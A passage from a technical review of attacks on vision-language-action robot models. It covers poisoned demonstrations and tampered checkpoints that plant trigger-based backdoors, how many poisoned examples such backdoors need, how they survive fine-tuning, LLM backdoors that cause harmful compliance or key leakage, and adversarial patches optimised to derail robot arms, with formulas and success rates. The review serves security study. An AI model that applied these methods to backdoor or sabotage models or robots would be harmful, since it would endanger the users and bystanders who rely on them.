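Li, Zhao and colleagues introduced an attack, BackdoorVLA, to make a robot carry out a longer sequence of actions. They poisoned 4% of the demonstrations by adding a trigger phrase to the instruction and an object to the scene, and replacing the actions with a sequence from elsewhere in the benchmark. A trial counted as a success only if the robot reproduced that sequence. The attack's average success rate was 75.35% for OpenVLA, 51.63% for SpatialVLA and 48.23% for π0-fast, a version of π0 that outputs tokens. On the LIBERO group with the longest tasks, the three models averaged 28%.

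The researchers also tested BackdoorVLA on a real Franka arm running π0-fast. Its normal task was to put a blue cup on a plate. They trained one backdoored model to put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin and another to put it on the plate. The attacks succeeded in 50% of triggered trials on average, while the models completed the normal task in 60% of trials without the trigger. An early version of DropVLA reached 20% on the same arm. The 20% figure isn't directly comparable with DropVLA's simulation results, because Li, Zhao and colleagues didn't use the 0.05-second limit.

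These more specific goals make the evidence easier to interpret. An unfamiliar word can make a clean robot fail, as smolVLA did, but a clean robot told to fetch soup will hardly ever accidentally pick up the attacker's object and put it where the attacker chose.

### Words, objects and starting poses

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) sorts triggers into words, pixels, physical objects and robot states. The type of trigger affects what an attacker needs at runtime. Any visitor might be able to leave an object on a table, but an attacker using a trigger word has to get it into the robot's instruction, and one using a dot in a fixed corner of the image needs access to the lens or the video feed.

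The evidence on whether words or visual triggers work better is mixed. With DropVLA's tiny amount of poison, word triggers were unstable, and adding a word to the red dot did not consistently help. A word trigger also failed to carry over to another group of tasks, where it succeeded only 0.72% of the time. But in the BackdoorVLA tests, a phrase alone worked in 66.68% of trials, an object alone in 46.21%, and the two together in 58.40%. When Li, Zhao and colleagues re-ran the early version of DropVLA with 4% poison, a word again did better on average than a dot.

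The amount of poisoned data is a likely reason for the difference, since the two papers share most of their authors and a word trigger may need more examples than a dot. The tasks matter too. In LIBERO-Goal, where the objects and layout stay the same and only the instruction changes, BackdoorVLA's trigger phrase worked on OpenVLA in 100% of trials and its trigger object in 5.3%. Training on such tasks may make a model rely on the words and respond little to a new object.

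Even small objects can work as triggers. When Zhou and colleagues shrank the cookie packet to 0.1% of its original volume, about a tenth of its width, the attack still achieved its goal in 52.0% of trials, compared with 49.3% for the normal packet. However, a model trained with one size usually didn't react to another, so the attacker would have to bring an object that closely matched the one in the poisoned data. Similarly, DropVLA's dot often failed when the researchers moved it to a part of the image where it had never appeared in training.

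Visual triggers may also be less reliable outside a simulator, where lighting and camera angles vary. Guo and colleagues tested BadVLA's approach on real-world tasks and measured attack success rates of 54.4% to 76.2%, lower than most of their results in simulation. It was a baseline for their own attack, so they had less reason to optimise it.

Their alternative trigger is the position of the robot's joints at the start of a task. They used a substitute for the victim's model to search for a small change in pose that would work, then poisoned 10% of the data by pairing that pose with the reversed movements described earlier. They report that the robot failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of triggered trials across five models and five real tasks, with 100 trials per task. The success rate without the trigger fell by at most 3.7 percentage points.

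The paper gives no triggered result for the unpoisoned models, so it is unclear how many of these failures came from the unusual starting pose alone. A simulation result adds to the doubt. On the longest LIBERO tasks, the poisoned version of ACT, a small imitation-learning model, failed 51.7% of the time without the trigger, but the attack success rate with the trigger was only 45.7%. If that rate counts every failure, the trigger did not make ACT fail more often on those tasks.

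Someone also has to put the arm in the trigger pose. Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician who resets the joints during normal work. They argue that visual triggers would also need an insider in a closed factory. A technician could sabotage the robot in simpler ways, but a slightly different pose would probably leave less evidence. A dataset's owner could use the same method legitimately, by planting a harmless response to a secret pose and later testing whether someone else's model was trained on the data.

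### Poisoned data or a tampered checkpoint

In every attack described so far except BadVLA, the attacker only needs to alter or add demonstrations before deployment. In BadVLA, the attacker controls the training procedure and can read the model's weights, as a company that trains models for customers could.

BadVLA trains the model in two stages. The first changes the perception module, f, which turns images into internal features. With f_0 for the original module, x_i for an ordinary input and x_i ⊕ τ for the same input with the trigger, training minimises

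$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|f(x_i)-f_0(x_i)\right\|^2 - \beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|f(x_i\oplus\tau)-f(x_i)\right\|^2$$

The first term keeps the features of ordinary images close to the original ones. The second term has a minus sign, so training pushes the features of triggered images away from those of ordinary images. β sets the balance between the two terms. The cosine similarity between the features of an image with and without the trigger fell from 0.98 before this stage to 0.21 after it, where 1 means that the features point in the same direction.

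In the second stage, the attacker freezes the perception module and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations. That part learns to act on ordinary features but not on the displaced ones, so the arm moves incorrectly when the trigger appears. Without the trigger-separation term, average attack success fell from 98.8% to 1.2%. Without the second stage, the robot also failed at its normal tasks.

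The backdoored OpenVLA completed at most 5% of tasks in any LIBERO group when the trigger was present, whether that was a block of pixels, a red mug or a stick. Without the trigger it completed at least 93.3%, and the backdoor largely survived fine-tuning on other tasks. BadVLA's success measure also accounts for how an unpoisoned model behaves with the same trigger in view, which corrects for the kind of problem that weakens the one-episode smolVLA result. But the method never pairs the trigger with a chosen action, so an attacker can make the robot fail without controlling what it does instead.

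BadVLA's threat model lets the attacker change the loss function and the optimisation as well as the training samples, which makes it checkpoint tampering. Somebody who can only upload episodes to a shared dataset can't change the loss function or the optimisation. Papers often call this kind of attack data poisoning. Li, Zhao and colleagues write that all existing VLA backdoors, including BadVLA, follow the data-poisoning paradigm, and Xu, Li and colleagues credit BadVLA with high success under "minimal poisoning".

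GoBA successfully poisoned OpenVLA just by adding demonstrations, so *BadVLA*'s earlier argument that ordinary data poisoning doesn't work on VLAs was too broad. *BadVLA*'s data-poisoning baseline paired a visual trigger with random actions, and the resulting model completed no tasks, with or without the trigger. GoBA's demonstrations probably worked because they showed a consistent, purposeful movement that the model could learn.

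An, Luo and colleagues argue more narrowly in *FlowHijack* that backdoors designed for models with token output can't be directly applied to flow matching. Their attack targets the process that turns random noise into a movement. But GoBA's poisoned demonstrations worked better on π0, which uses flow matching, than on OpenVLA. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* suggests that data attacks can work across different designs because the models all learn from demonstrations, even though they produce actions in different ways.

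Even an attack that needs only altered data may depend on choices that a real attacker wouldn't control. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that BackdoorVLA's success first rose and then fell as training continued, and they chose a training length for each model partly for that reason. An attacker who only contributed episodes would have to accept whatever length the victim chose.

In *FlipVLA* (2026), the attacker reads the trained model's weights, finds a small number of bits to change, and flips them so that the robot fails when a particular object is in view. The attack uses no poisoned demonstrations or further training.

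| Attack | Trigger | Intended effect | What the attacker needs before deployment | What someone must do at runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | Word | Arm holds one pose | Added data | Put the word in the instruction |
| DropVLA | Dot, object or word | Gripper opens | Altered data | Supply the trigger at the chosen moment |
| SilentDrift | Dot in the image | Arm drifts off target | Altered data | Show the dot as the arm nears its target |
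| State Backdoor | Starting pose | Task fails | Altered data and a substitute model | Set the arm's joints |
| GoBA | Object | Robot moves the attacker's object | Added data | Place the object in view |
| BackdoorVLA | Word and object | Robot carries out another sequence | Altered data | Supply both |
| BadVLA | Pixel block or object | Task fails | Control of training | Show the trigger |
| FlipVLA | Object | Task fails | Ability to read and change the weights | Place the object in view |

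These differences in access determine which checks might catch an attack. A search of the training data could expose the first six attacks in the table. It would not expose FlipVLA, nor would it expose BadVLA if the attacker supplied only the finished weights. Checking a downloaded checkpoint against a published hash would reveal flipped bits, but not a backdoor already in the publisher's copy.

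## How much poison is needed and whether it survives further training

Researchers have mostly tested these attacks on small collections of demonstrations. Guo and colleagues, for example, had 100 demonstrations of each task, so poisoning 10% meant altering ten. Developers pretrain on far larger collections, and they or their customers then often fine-tune the model on clean data. Poisoning the pretraining data works only if the clean examples in it don't dilute the poison and later training doesn't erase it.

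### A fixed share or a fixed number

Let N be the number of examples in the training set and n the number that are poisoned. An attack might need a fixed share of the data, α\*, or a fixed number of examples, n\*:

$$n \ge \alpha^{*} N \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge n^{*}$$

Adding clean data can protect a model if attacks need to poison a fixed share of the training data, but not if they need a fixed number of poisoned examples. In the second case, opening a collection to more contributors only gives attackers more chances to reach that number, n\*.

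In theory, even a tiny share is enough if the trigger never appears in clean data, but a real model has to see the poison often enough to learn from it. If training draws S examples at random, the expected number of poisoned draws is

$$E = \frac{S\,n}{N}$$

When training passes over the data once, it uses each poisoned example once, however large the dataset is. But robot developers often go over a small dataset many times, for a number of steps they choose in advance. If they added clean data without training for longer, training would use poisoned examples less often, in proportion to their reduced share of the data. Whether the number of poisoned examples or their share matters could therefore depend on how the developer trains.

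The best evidence comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models got more text, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, a trigger and then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

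An attack counted as a success if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the output is, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise was over 200 at every model size. The effect changed little with model size, although the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's, a more than twentyfold drop.

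Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. Each of these runs went over its data once, so E again equalled n. In another experiment, they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% and measured the attack's success during training. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far, which suggests that E is the quantity to track.

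The number of poisoned examples needed varies a great deal with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that the number mattered and the share of the data didn't. But its backdoor, which makes a software agent leak passwords and keys, never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining data of language models, then trained the models on clean data to run computer commands. They counted an attack as successful if the model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, attacks on a four-billion-parameter model succeeded for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a certain kind of ordinary file path, but for only 10.5% when it was a rare string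 of symbols. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the rare string worked for only 1.4%. The test was harder than Souly and colleagues' because the backdoor had to survive several rounds of clean training and then produce a working command.

### Three episodes or 230

Bühler and Schutera disabled their arm with three poisoned episodes among 320 clean ones, or about 1% of the data. They project that the same share of the 22,900 community episodes in the LeRobot collection would be about 230 episodes. If the number needed doesn't grow with the dataset, an attacker might need only a handful, perhaps the same three, or 0.013% of the collection.

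Their experiment can't distinguish between the two hypotheses because they never varied the number of clean episodes. No published robot experiment appears to settle the question at pretraining scale. A direct test would keep the same few poisoned episodes while adding more clean ones, once with a fixed training length and once with a length that grows with the data.

An attacker could probably poison either three episodes or 230, because altering existing recordings takes little effort. The difference matters more to a defender. If a filter catches 90% of 230 poisoned episodes, the remaining 23 are 0.1% of the collection. That is too few if the attack needs 1%, but more than seven times the number required if three are enough.

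The figure of 250 documents cannot be applied directly to robots. The LeRobot collection has 10.6 million frames, or about 460 per episode, and each frame can start a training example. Three episodes can therefore provide well over a thousand examples, although each of Bühler and Schutera's episodes showed a single frozen image. A large collection also covers many robots and tasks, and a model trained on a trigger in one tabletop scene might not respond to the same object or word elsewhere.

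### Harder goals need more poison

Bühler and Schutera only had to teach the model one fixed pose. Making a robot abandon the user's task and complete a different one is much harder. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (November 2026) tested this by poisoning 1% of the demonstrations, or five for each group of LIBERO tasks. When an extra object such as a cup appeared, the robot was supposed to pick it up and put it down stably in a place the attacker had chosen.

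They compared their method with GoBA and BackdoorVLA, which both train on a mixture of clean and poisoned demonstrations. The table gives averages over the four LIBERO groups, with 500 triggered trials per group. The last column shows how often an unpoisoned model failed the user's task with the trigger object present.

| Model | Attacker's task completed: GoBA | Attacker's task completed: BackdoorVLA | Attacker's task completed: new method | User's task failed: GoBA | User's task failed: BackdoorVLA | User's task failed: unpoisoned model |
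|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7.7% | 10.6% | 75.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% | 32.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 17.2% | 16.8% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 70.3% | 5.8% |
| π0 | 13.3% | 17.9% | 78.3% | 73.3% | 74.8% | 8.7% |
| π0.5 | 13.9% | 16.6% | 80.3% | 73.9% | 72.3% | 5.9% |

(OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous action chunks, and π0.5 is a successor to π0.)

With the two earlier attacks, every model completed the substituted task in under 18% of trials on average but failed the user's task in at least 70%. In one LIBERO group, OpenVLA-OFT nearly always approached the cup. With GoBA, about half of all trials then failed between lifting the cup and releasing it. With BackdoorVLA, 45% failed between releasing the cup and the cup coming to rest on the plate. Five demonstrations seem to have taught the model which object to reach for, but not how to complete the task.

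GoBA's developers poisoned 10% of the data in their own tests, and the attack achieved its goal with π0 in 97.0% of trials. The smaller dose probably explains much of the fall to 13.3%, since the *Sparse Poison* researchers also found that the earlier attacks worked better with more poison. But the object and the goal were different too, and the comparison may be unfair to the earlier attacks. For OpenVLA-OFT, the researchers trained the two older methods from the base weights but started their own from a model they had already trained extensively on clean demonstrations. On the longest tasks, GoBA's model had a clean success rate of only 58.2%, compared with a published 94.5% for an unpoisoned model, so some of its failures with the cup may just reflect poor handling.

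The new method averaged 78.2% across the four models. It first uses the model's weights to compute a texture, size and position for the trigger object that draw the model's attention and push its output towards the attacker's actions. It then trains two sets of added weights, one on clean demonstrations and one on poisoned ones, and merges both into the model. Separate training stops the clean examples, which outnumber the poisoned ones 99 to one, from overwriting what the model learns from the poison. The method requires control of the training procedure, so the result doesn't show what somebody could achieve by uploading five episodes.

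Most of the improvement may nevertheless have come from the trigger. On OpenVLA-OFT in one LIBERO group, the special training reached 20.4% with an ordinary object as the trigger. The computed trigger with a single set of added weights reached 68.8%, and the full method reached 86.4%. Someone who only contributes data could compute a trigger using a public model, but the 68.8% run may also have benefited from other parts of the researchers' training procedure, so it isn't a clean test of a data-only attack.

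Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *ATAAT* that an attacker can achieve a chosen goal without controlling training. They poisoned 5% of OpenVLA's fine-tuning data and measured how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen action. The data-only version of their attack succeeded in 85.9% and 83.5% of trials on two LIBERO groups, compared with 74.8% and 72.5% for a version that edits the weights directly.

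The data-only version adds a faint pattern to each poisoned image. Chen and colleagues compute the pattern with a public vision-language model so that learning from the poisoned data conflicts less with learning from the clean data. Without the pattern, success on the longest tasks fell from 84.7% to 3.2%. They argue that this conflict makes ordinary data poisoning fail, but GoBA's success suggests otherwise. Their comparison attacks look unusually weak, since the models they poisoned with older methods completed at most 17.5% of normal tasks.

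*Sparse Poison* tested π0.5 on a real arm, using two poisoned demonstrations and 200 clean ones for each of four tasks. With the trigger present, the robot placed the attacker's cup on a plate in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%) and completed the user's task in only 8. Without the trigger, it completed the user's task in 48 of 80. One model was trained on all four tasks with the same attacker's goal, so its training data included eight demonstrations of that goal.

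### What clean fine-tuning removes

Fine-tuning on clean data does little to remove a backdoor directly, because the trigger never appears in the data and the hidden behaviour therefore never adds to the loss. If the backdoor fades, that is a side effect of other changes to the weights.

Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, though every version had worked almost perfectly at first. Hu and colleagues saw almost no weakening over three stages of clean training. With the file-path trigger, success was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Larger models kept the backdoor better, with final success rates of 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion.

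The backdoor in *Sparse Poison* also survived clean fine-tuning. After 5,000 steps, OpenVLA-OFT still completed the attacker's task in 73.4% of triggered trials, down from 86.4%. Its clean success rate fell from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the drop in attack success probably came from a general loss of skill.

*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents INFUSE, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning. It assumes the attacker fully controls a checkpoint before releasing it but can't see the user's data or interfere with the user's training.

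The attacker first fine-tunes a clean model on several sets of tasks and measures how much each part changes. In OpenVLA, the parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that take in the joint positions and output the actions. The attacker then freezes everything except the stable parts and trains the backdoor into those, using demonstrations with a trigger object such as a blue mug. When users fine-tune the released checkpoint, most of the change happens in parts that don't hold the backdoor.

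Zhou, Wei and colleagues used BadVLA's success measure, which combines four task success rates. Let s be a success rate for the attacked model and c the corresponding rate for a clean model, with the subscript 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. The attack success rate is

$$A = \min\left(1,\ \left(1-\frac{s_1}{c_1}\right)\frac{s_0}{c_0}\right)$$

The score is the product of two factors. The first is the fraction of normal success that the attack removes when the trigger is present. The second reduces the score if the model has also become worse without the trigger. In one LIBERO group, the INFUSE model completed 2.0% of tasks with the trigger and 95.6% without it, while the clean model completed 96.2% with the trigger and 96.9% without it. The score is therefore (1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9), or 96.6%.

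After the researchers fine-tuned each attacked OpenVLA model on clean data, the average scores across four LIBERO groups were 7.8% for a simple baseline that pairs a visible patch with a malicious action, 31.7% for BadVLA and 95.3% for INFUSE. The same kind of backdoor scored 42.2% when they trained it into the whole model and 10.8% when they put it only in the parts that fine-tuning changes most. These results support their explanation that a backdoor's location determines whether it lasts.

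BadVLA's low score conflicts with its developers' finding that the backdoor largely survived fine-tuning on other tasks. Some of the difference may arise because Zhou, Wei and colleagues planted the backdoor in a base model and then fine-tuned that model as an independent user would. The amount of fine-tuning may also have differed. BadVLA was the main competitor to their method, so they had little reason to look for its best settings.

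INFUSE also worked on other models, scoring 85.9% on π0.5 and 91.7% on SpatialVLA, but the score measures the relative drop in success, so a small absolute change can look large. On a real Franka arm, the average score was 79.8%, but the clean model completed only 29.3% of tasks. The highest score there, 88.9% for putting an object in a box, represents a fall in success from 18% to 2%. The score also counts only lost success, so it can't show whether a robot still carries out an attacker's chosen task after fine-tuning.

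Zhou, Wei and colleagues say INFUSE survives "arbitrary user fine-tuning", which goes beyond their evidence. A user who replaced the model's image-processing part, or trained it much harder than the researchers did, would change the weights that hold the backdoor.

### Poisoned corpora and tampered checkpoints

An attacker who poisons a shared corpus has to choose the examples before knowing how much clean data a developer will add, how long training will last or what fine-tuning will follow. Any of these may make the attack fail. But one set of poisoned episodes can reach every model that developers later train on the corpus.

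An attacker who publishes a tampered checkpoint can use as much poisoned data as they like, so dilution isn't a concern. Poisoning only 1% of the data, as in *Sparse Poison*, mainly saves them from recording more demonstrations and helps preserve normal performance. They can also simulate the user's fine-tuning, as Zhou, Wei and colleagues did, and keep adjusting the weights until the backdoor survives. The attack affects only people who use that checkpoint or a model derived from it.

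INFUSE's 95.3% therefore doesn't show what a stranger could do by uploading episodes, nor is the simple baseline's 7.8% a reason to trust a downloaded checkpoint. The 42.2% for a backdoor spread through the whole model is probably closer to what a poisoned corpus could leave behind after fine-tuning, although the attacker in that test still chose how heavily to weight the poisoned examples. An honest publisher can also unknowingly release a checkpoint trained on poisoned data. Clean fine-tuning has a better chance of weakening that backdoor because nobody would have deliberately moved it into the stable weights.

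## Attacks through cameras and other sensors

An attacker can mislead a trained model without touching its training data by changing what the robot's sensors pick up. Most research on such attacks concerns cameras. Of the 58 attacks that Liu, Guo and colleagues catalogued up to August 2026, 29 involve images or other raw sensor signals, and only four involve the robot's record of its own position and surroundings.

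### Computing an adversarial patch

In 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues introduced an attack on image classifiers that used adversarial patches, which are patterns computed to make a model err. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024) reported early tests of VLAs against patches, blur, noise and altered brightness. Later that year, Taowen Wang and colleagues published several kinds of patch designed for OpenVLA.

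Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, give the method in a general form. Let x be a camera image, δ the patch, and T a random choice of position, rotation and skew. M_T is a mask that equals 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and R(δ; T) is the patch as it looks after the change T. The altered image is

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - M_T)\odot x + M_T \odot R(\delta;\, T)$$

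where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker looks for the patch

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{S(\delta) < \rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,T}\left[J(\tilde{x};\, \pi)\right]$$

S(δ) is the patch's area, and ρ is the limit on that area. J measures the error of the model π, for example as the distance between its output actions with and without the patch. E is the average over scenes and placements.

To find δ\*, the attacker's software starts with a patch of random colours and pastes it into recorded images. It then uses the model's weights to calculate how a small change to each of the patch's pixels would affect J, adjusts the pixels to increase J, and repeats. Without the average over scenes and placements, the patch might work from only one angle in one room.

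Most of the experiments below that paste patches into images use a square covering about 5% of the image. Size makes a large difference. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests, the robot completed 79.8% of tasks with a patch covering 3% of the image, but only 20.8% with one covering 10%.

### What the attacker has to know

One of Taowen Wang and colleagues' attacks uses an objective J based on OpenVLA's action tokens, so computing the patch requires the whole model's weights and knowledge of how it encodes movements. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack, EDPA, that needs only the encoders, the parts of the model that turn the image and instruction into internal features. The patch pushes the features of each image region away from their normal values and disturbs the match between those regions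 and the words of the instruction, but the attacker doesn't control what the robot does instead.

Xu, Koh and colleagues ran each of 40 LIBERO tasks 50 times and repeated the whole test with three random seeds. OpenVLA failed 25.3% of runs with no patch, 46.7% with a patch of random noise, and all runs with the EDPA patch in view. More than a quarter of the increase in failures between no patch and the EDPA patch therefore came from having any unfamiliar square in the image.

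Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't read the target model. Their attack, UPA-RFAS, computes the patch on an open model and relies on related models having similar features. In their comparison, a linear formula based on one model's features explained about 65% of the variation in another's. A patch that changes the open model's features a lot should therefore change the target's features too. The attack also directs the model's attention from the most influential words in the instruction to the patch, wherever the patch appears in the image.

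A UPA-RFAS patch computed on OpenVLA cut the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a closely related model, from 98.3% to 5.8%. Versions of OpenVLA-OFT trained separately on each task group were less affected, averaging 43.5%. π0's success rate fell only from 92% to 86%. Random noise alone lowered π0's success rate by 4.8 points in Xu, Koh and colleagues' tests, so the computed pattern may account for only a small part of this six-point fall.

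Lu and colleagues also report "physical" results, with success rates of 40.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 83.5% for π0. They computed these patches from recordings of real robots but tested them in simulation.

Patches often end up looking like parts of a robot, even when the attacker didn't intend it. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) describes patches with joints, metallic textures and grippers, and Xu, Koh and colleagues saw arm-like shapes in every patch they examined. They suspect that the image encoders rely too heavily on the appearance of robot arms, because an arm takes up much of nearly every training image.

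Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, measured how adversarial patches affect the model's internal features. Some patches produced features like those of a robot, as if a second arm had entered the scene. *VLA-Hijack* instead suppressed the features of the real arm. An error about the robot itself can disrupt almost any task, which may explain why patches work on tasks the attacker never saw. Wang, Xu and Li computed seven kinds of patch using one group of LIBERO tasks, and each cut OpenVLA's success rate to 10% or less in all four groups.

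An attacker may also have little footage of the task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) computed patches from only the first 10 to 40 frames of a run. They put the patch where the model's attention was strongest in the last of these frames, then optimised it to move attention away from the objects named in the instruction and bend the arm's path.

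When the new attack was given 30 frames, OpenVLA failed 81.0% of simulated runs, compared with about 59% under one of the older attacks given the same footage. With ten frames, the new attack's average failure rate fell to 58.7%. The attacker still needs information from inside the model, including its attention. Computing a patch took about 50 seconds on a data-centre processor, and printing it would take longer, so a real attacker would probably have to use it on a later run of the same task.

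### Choosing the action or the object

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents DURA, an attack that makes natural-looking patches meant to cause a robot to take a particular action, such as staying still. It alters an ordinary picture using a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the attack adjusts the picture so that it is more likely to produce the chosen action, while the generator keeps it looking natural.

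An attacker with white-box access can calculate how to change the patch, while one with black-box access tries random variations and favours those that bring the model's output closer to the chosen action. The researchers put the black-box method at about 205,000 queries per patch. A robot that requests a new chunk of actions two or three times a second would take about a day to send that many, so the volume alone might not look suspicious to a company that serves a fleet. But the queries would repeat the same scenes with only the patch changing.

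Han and colleagues counted any failure of the user's task as a successful attack. They separately measured the share of steps on which the robot performed the attacker's chosen action. For OpenVLA, this share averaged 82.0% with white-box patches and 67.3% with black-box patches, compared with 25.0% with no patch, perhaps because a working arm is often nearly still. They used six automated measures to judge how natural the patches looked and did not report asking people whether they noticed the patches.

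Liu, Lin and colleagues (November 2026) introduced OAPA in *One Patch, Many Policies*. This patch lets an attacker choose which object the robot will have trouble with. It is a 25-centimetre square that lies under the chosen object. They computed it on FastWAM, a world action model, to change the features the model produces just before its actions. In the tests, a simulator drew the square in correct perspective for both a fixed camera and a wrist camera, and hid any part an object covered. EDPA's two-camera tests instead used a separate patch for each camera, which one printed sheet couldn't reproduce.

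Six LIBERO tasks involve moving two objects. Liu, Lin and colleagues moved the patch from beneath the first object to beneath the second without recomputing it, then ran each task ten times on each of five models. Only 10 of the 300 runs succeeded with one version of the patch, and 7 with another. The robot had already finished moving the first object in 87% and 90% of the failed runs, respectively, so the attack had mostly disrupted the handling of the second. It was less selective with π0, which failed to finish moving the first object in about a third of its failed runs.

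The relocation test did not include a harmless patch for comparison, so any bright square under the second object could have caused some of these failures. In the main tests, a random pattern under the first object cut the success rate on the longest tasks to between 42% and 82%, depending on the model.

The table gives average success rates in simulation across four LIBERO groups. A harmless patch is random noise or, for DURA, an ordinary picture. The DURA figures are for black-box attacks. A dash means the paper gives no comparable figure.

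| Patch | What the attacker needs | Model under attack | No patch | Harmless patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPA | The target's encoders | OpenVLA | 74.7% | 53.3% | 0% |
| EDPA | The target's encoders | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 85.7% | 35.2% |
| EDPA | The target's encoders | π0 | 85.4% | 80.6% | 53.9% |
| UPA-RFAS | OpenVLA's weights | OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | – | 5.8% |
| UPA-RFAS | OpenVLA's weights | π0 | 92.0% | – | 86.0% |
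| Wang, Han and colleagues | Information from inside the target and 30 frames of a run | OpenVLA | – | – | 19.0% |
| DURA | Queries to the target | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 60.5% | 14.0% |
| DURA | Queries to the target | π0-FAST | 85.5% | 79.2% | 0% |
| OAPA | FastWAM's weights | OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% |
| OAPA | FastWAM's weights | π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% |

The studies used different patch sizes and positions, so the attacks can only be compared roughly. When Liu, Lin and colleagues recomputed UPA-RFAS on FastWAM and put the patch under objects, π0's success rate fell to 49.0%, compared with 86.0% in the original test. Position matters for OAPA too, since the same patch left π0 with a success rate between 50% and 77% when it lay elsewhere on the table.

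### Printed patches on real robots

A printed patch has to work despite glare, imperfect colours and a changing view. Wang, Han and colleagues provide the best measurements of how well one does. They printed an 18-centimetre patch and mounted it facing the overhead camera of a ROKAE arm running OpenVLA. They ran each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The patch reduced the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between two bowls.

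These trials had no harmless printed patch for comparison. In the EDPA simulations, however, random noise lowered OpenVLA's performance by about 21 points, so the computed pattern probably caused much of these 60- and 50-point falls. The conditions also favoured the attacker, since the patch faced a single camera almost directly.

Evidence for the other designs is much more limited. Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times each with a printed patch, and the robot failed every time, but they give no success rate without the patch. Han and colleagues put a DURA patch in front of a Franka arm that was placing bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch appeared, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. They don't report the number of trials. Liu, Lin and colleagues found that printed OAPA patches disrupted a real robot, but their main paper gives no rates.

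### How errors grow or fade

A patch can affect every new image, so its effect depends on how well the robot corrects its earlier mistakes. Let e_t be the position error after step t, d the new error that the attack adds at each step, and k the fraction of the existing error that the model corrects. Then

$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t + d$$

When k is between 0 and 1, the error approaches d/k. When k is 0, the error grows by d at every step without limit. The example below uses invented numbers, with d set to 2 mm.

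| Step | Error if the model corrects half of it each step | Error if correction fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 mm | 2 mm |
| 2 | 3 mm | 4 mm |
| 5 | 3.9 mm | 10 mm |
| 50 | 4 mm | 100 mm |

An error of 4 mm might not stop a robot from picking up a cup, but an error of 100 mm almost certainly would. An attack can therefore do more damage by preventing the robot from correcting small errors, which then add up, than by making each error larger. A visual patch can do both, because the model uses the same images to plan its movements and to detect errors in them.

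Real errors don't follow such a simple formula, and robots sometimes recover from them. When Wang, Han and colleagues tested one of the older patches, the arm briefly left its normal path and then returned. In most cases, their own patch turned the model's intended direction by 30 to 60 degrees as soon as it appeared, and repeated attempts to recover often failed. The patch was less effective on a group of tasks with short, tightly constrained movements, where the robot could correct small deviations before the end. The Franka arm also recovered when the DURA patch disappeared, which suggests that a robot can start correcting its errors again once the camera view is clean.

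Longer tasks may be more vulnerable because errors have more time to grow, but the evidence doesn't isolate this effect. Under OAPA, π0's success rate was 3% on the longest LIBERO tasks and 37% on a group of shorter ones. But Liu, Lin and colleagues computed their patches using the longest tasks, so the patches may suit those tasks better.

### Textured objects, light and sound

Attackers can also put the pattern on the surface of a three-dimensional object. Jiawei Chen and colleagues did this against VLAs in *Tex3D* (2026), as did Yukun Dai and colleagues in *UniTexture* (2026). The attacker again searches for a pattern that increases the model's error, but must account for how it looks from different directions.

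A texture can stay consistent as the camera moves, but Liu, Lin and colleagues note that it ties the attack to the shape of the chosen object. *UniTexture* describes textures intended to work across tasks and steer a model towards an action the attacker chooses. Liu, Guo and colleagues warn that real-world tests of visual attacks in general still lag behind digital ones, because lighting, distance, occlusion and automatic exposure affect the result.

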